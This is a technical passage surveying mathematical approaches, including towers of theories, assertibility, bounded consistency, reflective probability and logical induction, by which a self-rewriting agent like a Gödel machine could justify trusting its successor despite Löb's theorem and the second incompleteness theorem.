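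An agent has no such alternative if it keeps A and its searcher and relies on the successor to find improvements that the agent hasn't thought of. This kind of rewrite matters most for a long series of self-improvements. The obstacle also depends on requiring proof. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

### One theorem for all later rewrites

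Schmidhuber answers the related question of whether a machine that improves its way of improving itself needs a further level of proof for that, and another level above it. He says that all these "meta-levels" collapse into one. Both sides of the target theorem already include all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate proof for each level.

This is a good answer to the worry about an endless series of proofs, because the target theorem, if it is true, covers everything that matters. But it doesn't show how the machine can prove the theorem when later rewrites depend on what A will prove. The candidate without a searcher makes no later rewrites, so the machine can finish its proof with a few lines of arithmetic. When the candidate has a searcher, the theorem also covers everything the searcher might do, and the short proof of it needs the premise that A is consistent.

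## What can an agent use in place of a proof of its own consistency?

Adding "A is consistent" as an axiom allows only one rewrite, because the successor has to do without that axiom. To get around this limit, some proposals give each successor a different formal system, some change the rule by which the agent acts, and some rely on less than a full proof of consistency.

### A tower of systems

The most direct method is to use a sequence of systems, each with axioms stating that the previous system's theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares start with T0, which is ZFC. T1 contains ZFC and, for every property φ, the axiom "for every n, if T0 proves φ(n), then φ(n)". T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 has axioms stating that the theorems of T6 are true, so it can justify installing a successor that uses T6, though not one that also uses T7. After seven rewrites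 the agent uses T0, and this argument can't justify another rewrite.

The designer has to believe that every system in the tower is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares note that this follows if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that one can't reach it from smaller sizes by collecting all the subsets of a set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists usually make the same assumption to prove that ZFC is consistent.

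A machine that rewrites itself once a day could start with T365 and keep going for a year. Fallenstein and Kumar recount in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied towers that continue past all the whole numbers. Let Tω contain the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and all the rest. An agent that uses Tω can approve a successor that uses Tn for any n, so the designer needn't fix the number of rewrites in advance, but the agent has to fix it at its first rewrite. Higher levels only postpone the choice, because any descent through them ends after finitely many steps.

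### A sequence without an end

The tower runs out because its numbers count down. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs systems F0, F1, F2 and so on, whose numbers count up. The system Fn is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then F(n+1) is consistent

This definition refers to the next system, whose definition refers to the one after it, so it is not obvious that exactly one sequence of systems fits. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof that exactly one does for a similar family of systems.

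Suppose an agent uses F5 and its successor will use F6. The agent can reason as follows:

1. The number 5 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, by a mechanical check.
2. F6 is consistent, from line 1 and the extra axiom of F5.
3. Every universal claim that F6 proves is therefore true, by Hilbert's argument.

The successor can reason in the same way about F7, and so on forever.

Fallenstein proves that all these systems are consistent if ZFC is. The argument begins inside ZFC, with the supposition that ZFC is inconsistent:

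1. Let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. The condition in the extra axiom of Fn is then false, so the axiom adds nothing, and Fn has the same theorems as Peano arithmetic.
2. F(n−1) is then Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is consistent", F(n−2) adds the consistency of that system, and so on down to F0. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then F0 is consistent", which is the same as "if F0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
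4. If F0 really were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction, and by line 3 it would prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, F0 is too. Each later system is also consistent, because if F(n+1) were inconsistent, Fn would prove both that F(n+1) is inconsistent and that it is consistent. The extra axioms are therefore true, and these systems, unlike Solovay's, have no false theorems.

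The second incompleteness theorem allows an endless sequence of systems in which each proves the next consistent, but not a circle, because the first system in a circle could combine the proofs into a proof of its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay with proving that a program can list such a sequence of sound systems. The same result shows that Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that every system in the list proves the next consistent. In Fallenstein's sequence, each agent checks only its own number. An agent that could prove that every check will succeed could prove that ZFC is consistent.

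The target theorem for discounted, computable rewards is a universal claim, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that agents with such utilities can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", where a finite calculation can determine whether the world is intact at any given time. The sequence doesn't let agents trust existence claims like "the button gets pressed eventually" in this way, so the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox fails.

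This trust is limited by a result about 2-consistency, a property that Łełyk and Walsh discuss. 2-consistency guarantees the truth of all theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", where a program can check the rest. No program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent systems in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. An agent has to be able to write down its successor's axioms, so it can't use a sequence that no program can list. This matters for a machine that maximises its long-run average reward, because the claims it needs to prove can have this form, such as "for every margin there is a time such that at every later time the average is above 0.5 minus that margin".

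Each system in Fallenstein's sequence proves slightly less than the one before, but the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength, stops decreasing after finitely many steps. If ZFC were inconsistent, the series of rewrites would end at the agent whose number encodes the contradiction, because that agent could prove only the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

### A stronger assumption outside the system

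A designer can also leave the agent's system alone and justify its theorems with an axiom that the system lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar do this in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They work with two copies of the logic, an outer one in which they reason and an inner one that they reason about. Their program produces theorems of the form "if inner logic proves φ, then φ" in these steps:

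1. The outer logic assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, and uses it to build a collection of sets in which every sentence of the inner logic is true or false.
2. By an earlier theorem, whatever the inner logic proves is true in every such collection.
3. For the given φ, the program proves that φ has the same meaning in this collection as it has outside.
4. So if the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true.

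This works only once, because the inner proof can't use the assumption about the cardinal. If the inner logic assumes one inaccessible cardinal, the outer logic has to assume two. In general, an inner logic with n inaccessible cardinals needs an outer logic with n + 1, so this leads to a tower of logics again.

Fallenstein and Kumar make the tower more useful by putting its height into the sentence that the agent has to prove. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs version v only if it comes with a proof of

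for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)

Suppose there are 100 such cardinals. The outer logic can then build a collection of sets that contains 99 of them, so every version with a valid proof is safe for 99 updates, and the original system is safe for 100. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update that must be safe, so every version can require the same sentence of its successor. In the simple tower, the agent had to move to a different system each time.

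To cover every finite number of updates, the designer has to assume that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. This assumption follows from ZFC plus the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is a larger kind of cardinal. Neither ZFC nor the agent can prove the assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the proofs of these principles but left applying the principles in a self-modifying system to future work.

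### Acting on what follows if A is consistent

The agent might not need to prove that its successor's theorems are true. In a mailing list post, *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that before a Gödel machine replaces its proof checker, it must prove "if the new checker accepts P, then P". Ben Goertzel suggested that it is enough to prove that either P is true or the old checker would have accepted P. Wei Dai similarly proposed that the machine prove only that the old and new checkers accept the same theorems. Proving this is often easy, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. Fallenstein and Kumar mention an existing proof checker, Milawa, that can replace itself if it proves something similar.

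But a proof that two checkers agree doesn't show whether installing the new one serves the machine's goals. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a post about self-modifying programs, replies that Dai's machine would have to choose actions that are good if A is consistent. It could then copy its theorem prover, but it couldn't justify copying the decision rule that allowed it to do so. Another commenter defends Dai, arguing that the machine should judge a rewrite by its expected consequences and doesn't need to consider consistency to calculate them. The first answers that the machine can't calculate those consequences without a proof that the new system is consistent, or a probability that it is.

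The reply is right. Suppose the agent takes an action if A proves "if A is consistent, this action is at least as good as the fallback", and suppose the target theorems are universal claims. The agent can approve a successor that acts on ordinary proofs in A, because a consistent A proves only true universal claims. A successor that follows the agent's own rule, however, acts on a target theorem S whenever A proves "if A is consistent, then S". S is then a theorem of the larger system made up of A and "A is consistent". To conclude that S is true, the agent needs the larger system to be consistent, which doesn't follow from the consistency of A.

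Solovay's system proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves "if this system is consistent, then S" for every sentence S. An agent that uses this system and follows the rule could therefore take any action. If the same agent followed the ordinary rule instead, and its rewards were discounted and computable, it would do at least as well as its fallback.

Another suggestion, in the comments on *AI reflection problem*, avoids the question by splitting the machine into two programs. A fixed program searches for proofs and rewrites a second program, which acts. The fixed program never has to approve a copy of itself, and it can find many simple improvements to the second program without being blocked by Löb's theorem. Another commenter points out that the second program might still change the fixed one, so the proofs would have to account for this.

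### Assertible instead of true

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a smaller problem. A machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved S, and S would entitle the machine to act. The machine can't act on the report, because it can't derive S from the fact that S has a proof. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, although it knows what the result will be.

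Weaver adds a new predicate to the system, "S is assertible", which means that S has a perfect justification. Its axioms include:

- If S, then S is assertible.
- "S or R" is assertible exactly if S is assertible or R is, and likewise for "and" and "for every".
- If "if S then R" is assertible and S is assertible, then R is assertible.

The logic has no axiom "if S is assertible, then S". The usual law that a sentence is either true or false doesn't cover sentences that contain the new predicate. A last axiom states that the main axioms are themselves assertible.

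The system can then go through any of its own proofs line by line and show that each line is assertible. It proves that every theorem of the system is assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate the second incompleteness theorem, because the system can't derive its consistency from the statement that its consistency is assertible.

In place of a proof of its own consistency, an agent can use a rule of action. If S would entitle the agent to act, then "S is assertible" entitles it to act in the same way. When an assistant reports a proof of S, the agent concludes that S is assertible and acts without seeing the proof.

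The designer now has to believe that the system never proves that something false is assertible. Weaver proves this for sentences of arithmetic if the original system is sound. It is not enough for the original system to be consistent, and his counterexample is again Solovay's system. That system proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, so its extended version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The extended version then proves that every other sentence is assertible too, which permits the agent to take any action.

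Successors that act on their own are harder to approve than an assistant that only reports. When one agent activates another, its conclusion about the goal has one more "it is assertible that" than the other agent's. If the second agent shows that "it is assertible that the goal will be achieved", the first can show only that "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". If the first agent may use the phrase seven times, its successor may use it six times, and the series ends after seven handovers.

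To remove the limit, Weaver introduces numbers κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, one for each agent, with the axioms κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1 and so on. No whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, since one can't count down forever. But any finite set of them holds if κ1 is large enough, so they cause no contradiction. Weaver admits that this solution is nonstandard and suggests thinking of κ1 as some unspecified, very large number. He assumes without proof that his theorems carry over to this system. Nothing in the derivation stops every agent from passing the task to the next, so the procrastination paradox could return. His more cautious proposal is to let the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine means restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

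### Giving up introspection

Weaver removes the step from "assertible" to "true". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, keeps the corresponding step for knowledge and removes a different one. He studies logics in which an agent reasons about what it knows and believes. Löb's theorem holds for belief under four conditions:

- The agent can form sentences about its own belief in those very sentences.
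- If it believes "if S then R" and also believes S, it believes R.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes S, it believes that it believes S.

Ahrenbach shows that the most common logics of knowledge and belief meet the last three conditions, so they collapse if the agent can form self-referential sentences. He drops the fourth condition, positive introspection, for both belief and knowledge. In one of his two replacements, an agent that believes S merely considers it possible that it knows S. The derivation of Löb's theorem then fails, and the agent can accept that whatever it knows is true.

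However, another contradiction doesn't need introspection. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L".

1. If the agent knows L, then L is true, because whatever it knows is true.
2. If L is true, the agent does not know L, by the definition of L.
3. The agent does not know L, from lines 1 and 2.
4. L is true, from line 3 and the definition of L.
5. The agent knows L, because it knows every theorem, and line 4 is one.

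Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's logics include both principles that the argument uses, and he insists that realistic agents can form sentences like L. His logics are therefore inconsistent for such agents, even though they block Löb's theorem. The argument does not apply to belief alone, because beliefs can be false, or to Weaver's system, because it has no counterpart to line 1.

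A proof-based agent can't give up introspection. If A proves S, a program can check the proof, and A can reproduce that check if it has enough arithmetic. A therefore proves that A proves S, whether or not the designer wants it to. Ahrenbach's approach could help only an agent whose beliefs are not the theorems of such a system.

### Consistency up to a length

A machine that runs for a limited time can only write down proofs up to some length, so it would be enough to rule out proofs of 0 = 1 in A up to that length. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in A has at most n symbols". If A is consistent, it proves Con(n) for every particular n, because there are only finitely many strings to check.

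Checking every possible proof one by one is infeasible, since 100 different symbols can form 10^2000 strings of 1,000 symbols. In the 1980s the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that, for a wide class of systems, Con(n) has much shorter proofs. The shortest has at most some constant times n symbols, and at least another constant times n/(log n)². These short proofs use a definition of truth. A can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. A can therefore prove that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line isn't 0 = 1. The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument.

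Now let an agent consider a successor that accepts only proofs of at most m symbols. Suppose that a calculation settles each of the successor's target theorems, and that the calculation takes at most c symbols when written out as a proof in A. Let k be the number of symbols needed to combine a sentence and its negation into a proof of 0 = 1. If the agent has proved Con(n), and n is at least m + c + k, it can argue as follows:

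1. Suppose the successor accepts a false target theorem. A then has a proof of that theorem with at most m symbols.
2. The calculation gives a proof of the theorem's negation with at most c symbols.
3. Together they make a proof of 0 = 1 with at most m + c + k symbols.
4. By Con(n), there is no such proof.
5. Every target theorem that the successor accepts is therefore true.

If proofs have up to 1 million symbols, calculations have up to 10 million, and combining them takes another 1,000, the agent needs Con(11,001,000). It doesn't have to predict which proofs the successor will find, because a single proof of Con(n) covers every possible run. If the successor receives one bit at each of 70 steps, tracing its code would mean going through about 10^21 runs.

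The length of the utility calculation may be the larger problem. A machine with 2^80 possible input histories may need more than 10^24 symbols to add up their utilities, and the agent can't write a proof of Con(n) for an n that large. But the designer can add Con(n) to A as an axiom, which saves the agent from having to prove it. If A is consistent, Con(n) is already a theorem of A, so the axiom adds no new theorems and can't cause a contradiction.

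A successor that also has such an axiom needs a smaller n. Its proofs are short because they can cite the axiom, but replacing the axiom with a full proof from A makes them much longer, and the agent's own n has to cover the full length. Andrew Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, as Ahrenbach mentions, so a length limit alone doesn't remove the obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a full proof of Con(n) takes 10n symbols and that A can verify Pudlák's construction. Each successor's n must then be slightly less than a tenth of its predecessor's. An agent that starts with n = 10^10,000,000,000, a number it can write in a few symbols, could justify nearly ten billion rewrites before n became too small.

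For a machine with a known, finite lifetime and utilities it can calculate, this removes most of the difficulty, and the designer assumes only that A is consistent. It doesn't help a machine with an unlimited lifetime, because no c is large enough for every calculation the successor might need.

### Weaker arithmetic

Dan Willard constructed systems that prove their own consistency because they have an axiom that states it. Such an axiom would make a system with ordinary arithmetic inconsistent, so Willard weakens the arithmetic. The second incompleteness theorem depends on a system's ability to build very large numbers that code complicated proofs, and multiplication makes numbers grow quickly. Willard's systems can still express statements about products, but they don't prove that every two numbers have a product. They use subtraction and division as basic operations instead, since these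 never produce larger numbers.

Some of Willard's systems prove that every two numbers have a sum, and they prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a method of proof that doesn't allow intermediate lemmas. Others can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but they don't prove that every number has a next number. A designer can strengthen Willard's systems by supplying them with translations of all the universal claims that Peano arithmetic proves.

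Willard's systems can prove their own consistency, but an agent would need more than that to approve a successor. The systems don't prove "if this system proves S, then S" for every S, only a weaker approximation of it. The designer would also have to do without the standard axioms of arithmetic, which the Gödel machine includes among its uncertainty axioms. Because Willard's systems can't assume that products always exist, an agent built on one couldn't use the usual theory of expected values, in which every term is a probability times a utility. Adding the missing axioms would make the second incompleteness theorem apply again.

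### One instance at a time

Sergei Artemov argues that the second incompleteness theorem doesn't prevent a system from proving its consistency, because consistency can be expressed as a series of statements instead of a single sentence about all numbers. For Peano arithmetic, the series has one statement for each derivation D, of the form "D does not prove 0 = 1". Artemov describes a program that takes any derivation and returns a proof in Peano arithmetic of the corresponding statement, and Peano arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds. He considers this a proof of consistency.

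An argument that Weaver gives for a different purpose shows why such a result may be weak evidence. Any system S that contains Peano arithmetic proves "for every g, S proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If g codes no such proof, S can check this. If g codes one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including the false statement that g doesn't. This reasoning is valid even if S is inconsistent. Artemov can reply that his program doesn't use the second case, since it builds each proof from a definition of truth that fits the given derivation.

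That reply doesn't help an agent approve its successor, however informative the individual proofs are. The comments on *AI reflection problem* discuss an earlier theorem of Artemov's, which implies that for any particular string t and sentence S, the agent can prove "if t is a proof of S, then S". A commenter objects that the agent has to approve its successor before anyone knows which proofs the successor will find, so it needs to prove the statement for every t at once. Weaver proves that no consistent system of this kind can always go from "for every n, I can prove φ(n)" to "for every n, φ(n)". An agent that checks each of its successor's proofs as they arrive needs only proof by instances, but that agent has to stay in charge.

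| Substitute | What the designer has to assume | What the agent can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of systems | Every system in the tower is consistent | As many rewrites as there are levels below the agent |
| Endless sequence | ZFC is consistent | Rewrites without end, if the target theorems are universal claims |
| Large cardinals | There are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t | Any finite number of updates, all under the same requirement |
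| Acting on "if A is consistent" | A remains consistent when "A is consistent" is added | A successor that acts on ordinary proofs in A, but not one with the agent's own rule |
| Assertibility | The original system is sound | An action for which an assistant reports a proof, and endless successors only with nonstandard numbers |
| Löb-safe logic | The agent's beliefs are not theorems of a formal system | No proof-based successor |
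| Consistency up to a length | A is consistent | A very long but finite series of rewrites, if calculations of limited length settle the target theorems |
| Weaker arithmetic | The weak system is consistent | Its own consistency, but not a successor's theorems in general |
| Proof by instances | A is consistent | A finished proof, but not a successor that will look for new ones |

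## Can the agent assign a probability to its own consistency?

People rarely prove that a method is reliable before they use it. They judge whether it is reliable enough for what is at stake. Suppose a Gödel machine has proved a target theorem for a rewrite. The rewrite gains 9 if the theorem is true and loses 40 if it is false. If the theorem is true with probability p, the expected gain is

9p − 40(1 − p) = 49p − 40

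which is positive if p is above 40/49, or about 0.82. An agent with a sensible value for p could accept this rewrite at 0.9 and refuse it at 0.7, without proving that A is consistent. But the uncertainty axioms in A can't supply such a p.

### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons we might not know what a computer will output. We may know the program but not its input, which depends on a coin toss. Or we may know both but not have had time to work out the result, for example when the program calculates the 87,653rd digit of π.

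Probability theory allows uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about a mathematical fact. Let D be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If D is true, it is true in every possible outcome, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies D. The probability axioms then require P(D) to be at least as high as the probability that 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. If D is false, the same argument gives not-D probability 1. Anyone who obeys the axioms must therefore be certain about the digit before calculating it, a requirement known as logical omniscience.

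The same applies to "A is consistent", which is true in every outcome or in none, so as an event it is either Ω or empty. A can prove that this event has probability 0 or 1, but if A is consistent, it can't prove that the probability is 1.

The target theorem has the opposite problem, because once A has proved it, A also proves that its probability is 1. The machine would therefore accept the rewrite even if a false theorem meant losing 40 million.

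### Probabilities for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proposal by Ian Hacking (1967) that relaxes the requirement so that an implication restricts a reasoner's probabilities only after the reasoner has proved it. The agent may then give D a probability of 0.1 until it has calculated the digit. It may also give "A is consistent" any probability as long as it finds no contradiction. But the proposal doesn't determine the probabilities the agent needs, which are the ones to use before it has a proof.

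Haim Gaifman (1964) described the probabilities of an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. Every theorem has probability 1, but a sentence that A neither proves nor refutes can have a probability in between. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that these probabilities, called coherent, correspond to a random choice among complete theories. To make this choice, we start with A and go through all sentences in a fixed order, skipping those already settled. At each remaining sentence S, we add S with probability equal to its conditional probability given the sentences added so far, and otherwise add not-S. The result is a consistent theory that settles every sentence, and the chance that it contains S is P(S).

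The walkthrough lists three rules for P:

- P(S) = P(S and R) + P(S and not-R)
- P(S) = 1 if S is a tautology
- P(S) = 0 if S is a contradiction

Commenters couldn't derive from these rules that "S and R" has the same probability as "R and S". They proposed adding a rule that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities.

Suppose P gives "A is consistent" a probability of 0.9. In the other 10% of cases, the random theory contains "A is inconsistent" and resembles Solovay's system, which is consistent but contains a false statement about numbers. These cases don't represent the possibility that A really proves 0 = 1, because A would then have no consistent completion and no such P would exist. Gaifman's probabilities therefore let the agent be uncertain about the sentence "A is consistent" while still assuming that A is consistent. They also assign probability 1 to every target theorem that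 A proves, so they don't help with the rewrite.

### A liar paradox for probabilities

An agent that acts on probabilities has to predict what a successor with the same probabilities will do, so its language needs a symbol for P itself. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true". Probabilities cause a similar problem if the agent knows its own exactly. Exact knowledge would mean that, for every sentence S and all fractions a and b,

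a < P(S) < b exactly if P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1".

1. If P(G) < 1, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1. This is what G states, so P(G) = 1.
2. If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain of G, and so is certain that P(G) < 1. Since it knows its probabilities exactly, P(G) < 1.

Each case contradicts itself, so no coherent P meets the condition.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, found by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They keep only one direction of the condition, which they call the reflection principle:

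if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

Step 1 still works, so P(G) = 1. Step 2 fails, because the agent's certainty that P(G) < 1 no longer implies that P(G) < 1. The agent is certain that P(G) is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99 and every other fraction below 1, so it is wrong about P(G) by only an infinitesimal amount.

The principle works because the intervals leave out their endpoints. Let H be the sentence "P(H) < 0.7". If P(H) were above 0.7, the agent would be certain that H is false, and P(H) would be 0. If P(H) were below 0.7, the agent would be certain that H is true, and P(H) would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so P(H) is exactly 0.7. The agent knows that P(H) lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it assigns probability 0.7 to P(H) being below 0.7 and 0.3 to P(H) being 0.7 or higher.

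The proof that such a P exists starts by describing each coherent function by the open intervals that contain its values. For any such function, there are coherent functions that assign probability 1 to its description. A fixed-point theorem then shows that at least one function assigns probability 1 to its own description. The proof doesn't give a way to calculate P, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible.

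*How to express self-referential probability* avoids the paradox differently, by adapting a construction that Saul Kripke used for truth. Some sentences then have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the range may be as wide as 0 to 1. An agent with that range for its target theorem couldn't tell whether p is above 0.82.

### What a reflective agent can't believe about itself

A function P that satisfies the reflection principle can't be certain that it does. Suppose it were certain of the principle and of its own coherence:

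1. The agent could reason that if P(G) < 1, then it is certain that P(G) < 1, and therefore P(G) = 1.
2. It would conclude that P(G) is not below 1. G would then be false, so P(G) would be 0.
3. But the reflection principle makes P(G) equal to 1, as shown above.

*reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result similar to the second incompleteness theorem, and settling for less than certainty does not avoid it. P can be certain of its own coherence alone, but it must give probability 0 to the combination of its coherence and the reflection principle. This rules out the plan that led to the post, which was to give the principle a small positive probability and then let the agent condition on it repeatedly.

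Countable additivity causes a further difficulty. The agent is certain of each of "P(G) < 1", "P(G) > 0.9", "P(G) > 0.99" and so on. By countable additivity, it is also certain that they are all true together, but no real number satisfies them all. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that a coherent, reflective P gives probability 0 to every set of standard theories. In a standard theory, the statements about whole numbers are true and the symbol for P stands for a function with ordinary real values. The post also constructs a measure on the standard theories that satisfies a version of the reflection principle but is only finitely additive. The choice between finite and countable additivity makes no difference in a finite space, but it matters for an agent that reasons about its own probabilities.

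### The button again

Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox returns in this logic, and *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports the same result. The argument is much the same as for the imaginary device that gives the probabilities of programs' outputs, but it uses the reflection principle instead of the device. Every agent is certain that a later one will press the button, so none presses it. Agents that are more cautious about waiting still don't press. If each presses only when the probability that a later agent will press is below 0.999, that probability is always at least 0.999.

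Discounting may help here too, and Fallenstein suggested allowing any utility for which sufficiently late actions make little difference.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues give up logical omniscience and require only that an agent's mistakes not be too easy to exploit. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence S pays 1 dollar if S is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The market opens every day with new prices, while a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, the process might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

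A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. Each day, we value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

This criterion weakens a classic argument for the probability axioms, in which a bookmaker can take money from anyone who violates them. Demski and colleagues point out that the bookmaker has to know every logical consequence of the victim's beliefs. Polynomial-time traders don't need to know all of those consequences.

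Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give "the n-th digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 0.1 for large n, long before anyone calculates the digit.

It also becomes confident that A has no short proof of a contradiction. Let Con(n) again be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in A has at most n symbols". If A is consistent, the price of Con(n) on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If it did not, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 0.9, wait for A to prove the sentence, collect a dollar and repeat. The same argument works for proof lengths that grow much faster, such as 2^n on day n.

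The price of the full sentence "A is consistent" also settles down, but if A neither proves nor refutes the sentence, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. To see why it can't reach 1, consider a trader that bets on "A is inconsistent". It buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. It never spends more than

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

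dollar. If the price fell to 0, the trader would collect more and more shares. A never refutes "A is inconsistent", so there would always be an assignment, consistent with the published theorems, in which each share pays a dollar. The trader would then exploit the market. A trader that buys shares in "A is consistent" keeps that price from falling to 0 in the same way.

A logical inductor can therefore hold a stable, intermediate probability that A is consistent. But the logical induction criterion doesn't determine that probability, so one inductor may settle at 0.6 and another at 0.9.

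The results also assume that A is consistent. If the published theorems contradict each other, no assignment fits them, and the criterion no longer rules out any prices. An agent that seriously doubts A's consistency should therefore use an inductor that learns from a weaker system. For example, it could use the theorems of Peano arithmetic to judge ZFC. If ZFC proves 0 = 1, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, and the price of "ZFC is consistent" falls to 0. The agent still has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but that is a much weaker assumption.

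Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that may take are poor. A Gödel machine that used it and had to decide on a rewrite soon might still have almost arbitrary probabilities.

### Estimates from incomplete arguments

An agent might also estimate the probability of a mathematical claim from an argument that falls short of a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments that treat two facts as independent until someone finds a connection. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up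 to N, and therefore infinitely many overall. Known connections between the two facts raise the estimate for pairs up to N by about 30%, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs.

The same argument also predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounts for bad luck in the distribution of the primes, but not for the possibility of having missed a connection. An agent that compared this probability with 0.82 would accept a disastrous rewrite.

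A naive version of the method is just as unreliable about consistency. "A is consistent" means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which amounts to infinitely many claims, one for each number. If the agent treats these claims as independent and multiplies their probabilities, it generally gets 0, whatever A is. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good method of estimation should have, including respect for proofs, and know of no method that has them all.

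### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Another approach to trusting a successor also uses probabilities. Demski and colleagues study when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to change its own future behaviour. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. After heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars, and after tails it pays the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars, so the updateless agent pays even after it sees heads.

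In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself. They assume that utility depends only on how the agent behaves, so the agent can always do as well by behaving as its rewritten version would. But this agent makes all its decisions in one huge calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

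The other version chooses one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green twice, 5 dollars for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it chooses red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is 4.50 dollars for red and only 1 dollar for green. It may therefore choose red twice, when it would have done better to rewrite itself.

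The main theorem states that this second kind of agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action either, given five assumptions:

- A self-modification fixes the agent's action after one other observation, and that action is not itself a self-modification.
- Fixing an action in this way is worth exactly as much as taking it without being forced to.
- The agent expects its way of choosing to achieve the highest value available.
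- The agent has no coordination problem of the kind in the button example.
- The agent knows that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility.

Suppose that after a red light the agent can take an action worth 0.8 or one worth 0.6. It could rewrite itself now so that it has to take the first. But it expects to choose the best action anyway, so leaving the choice open is worth at least 0.8, and the rewrite gains nothing. The agent doesn't have to know which action it will choose. Without the third assumption, the agent might value its own free choice at only 0.7, and it would then prefer the rewrite.

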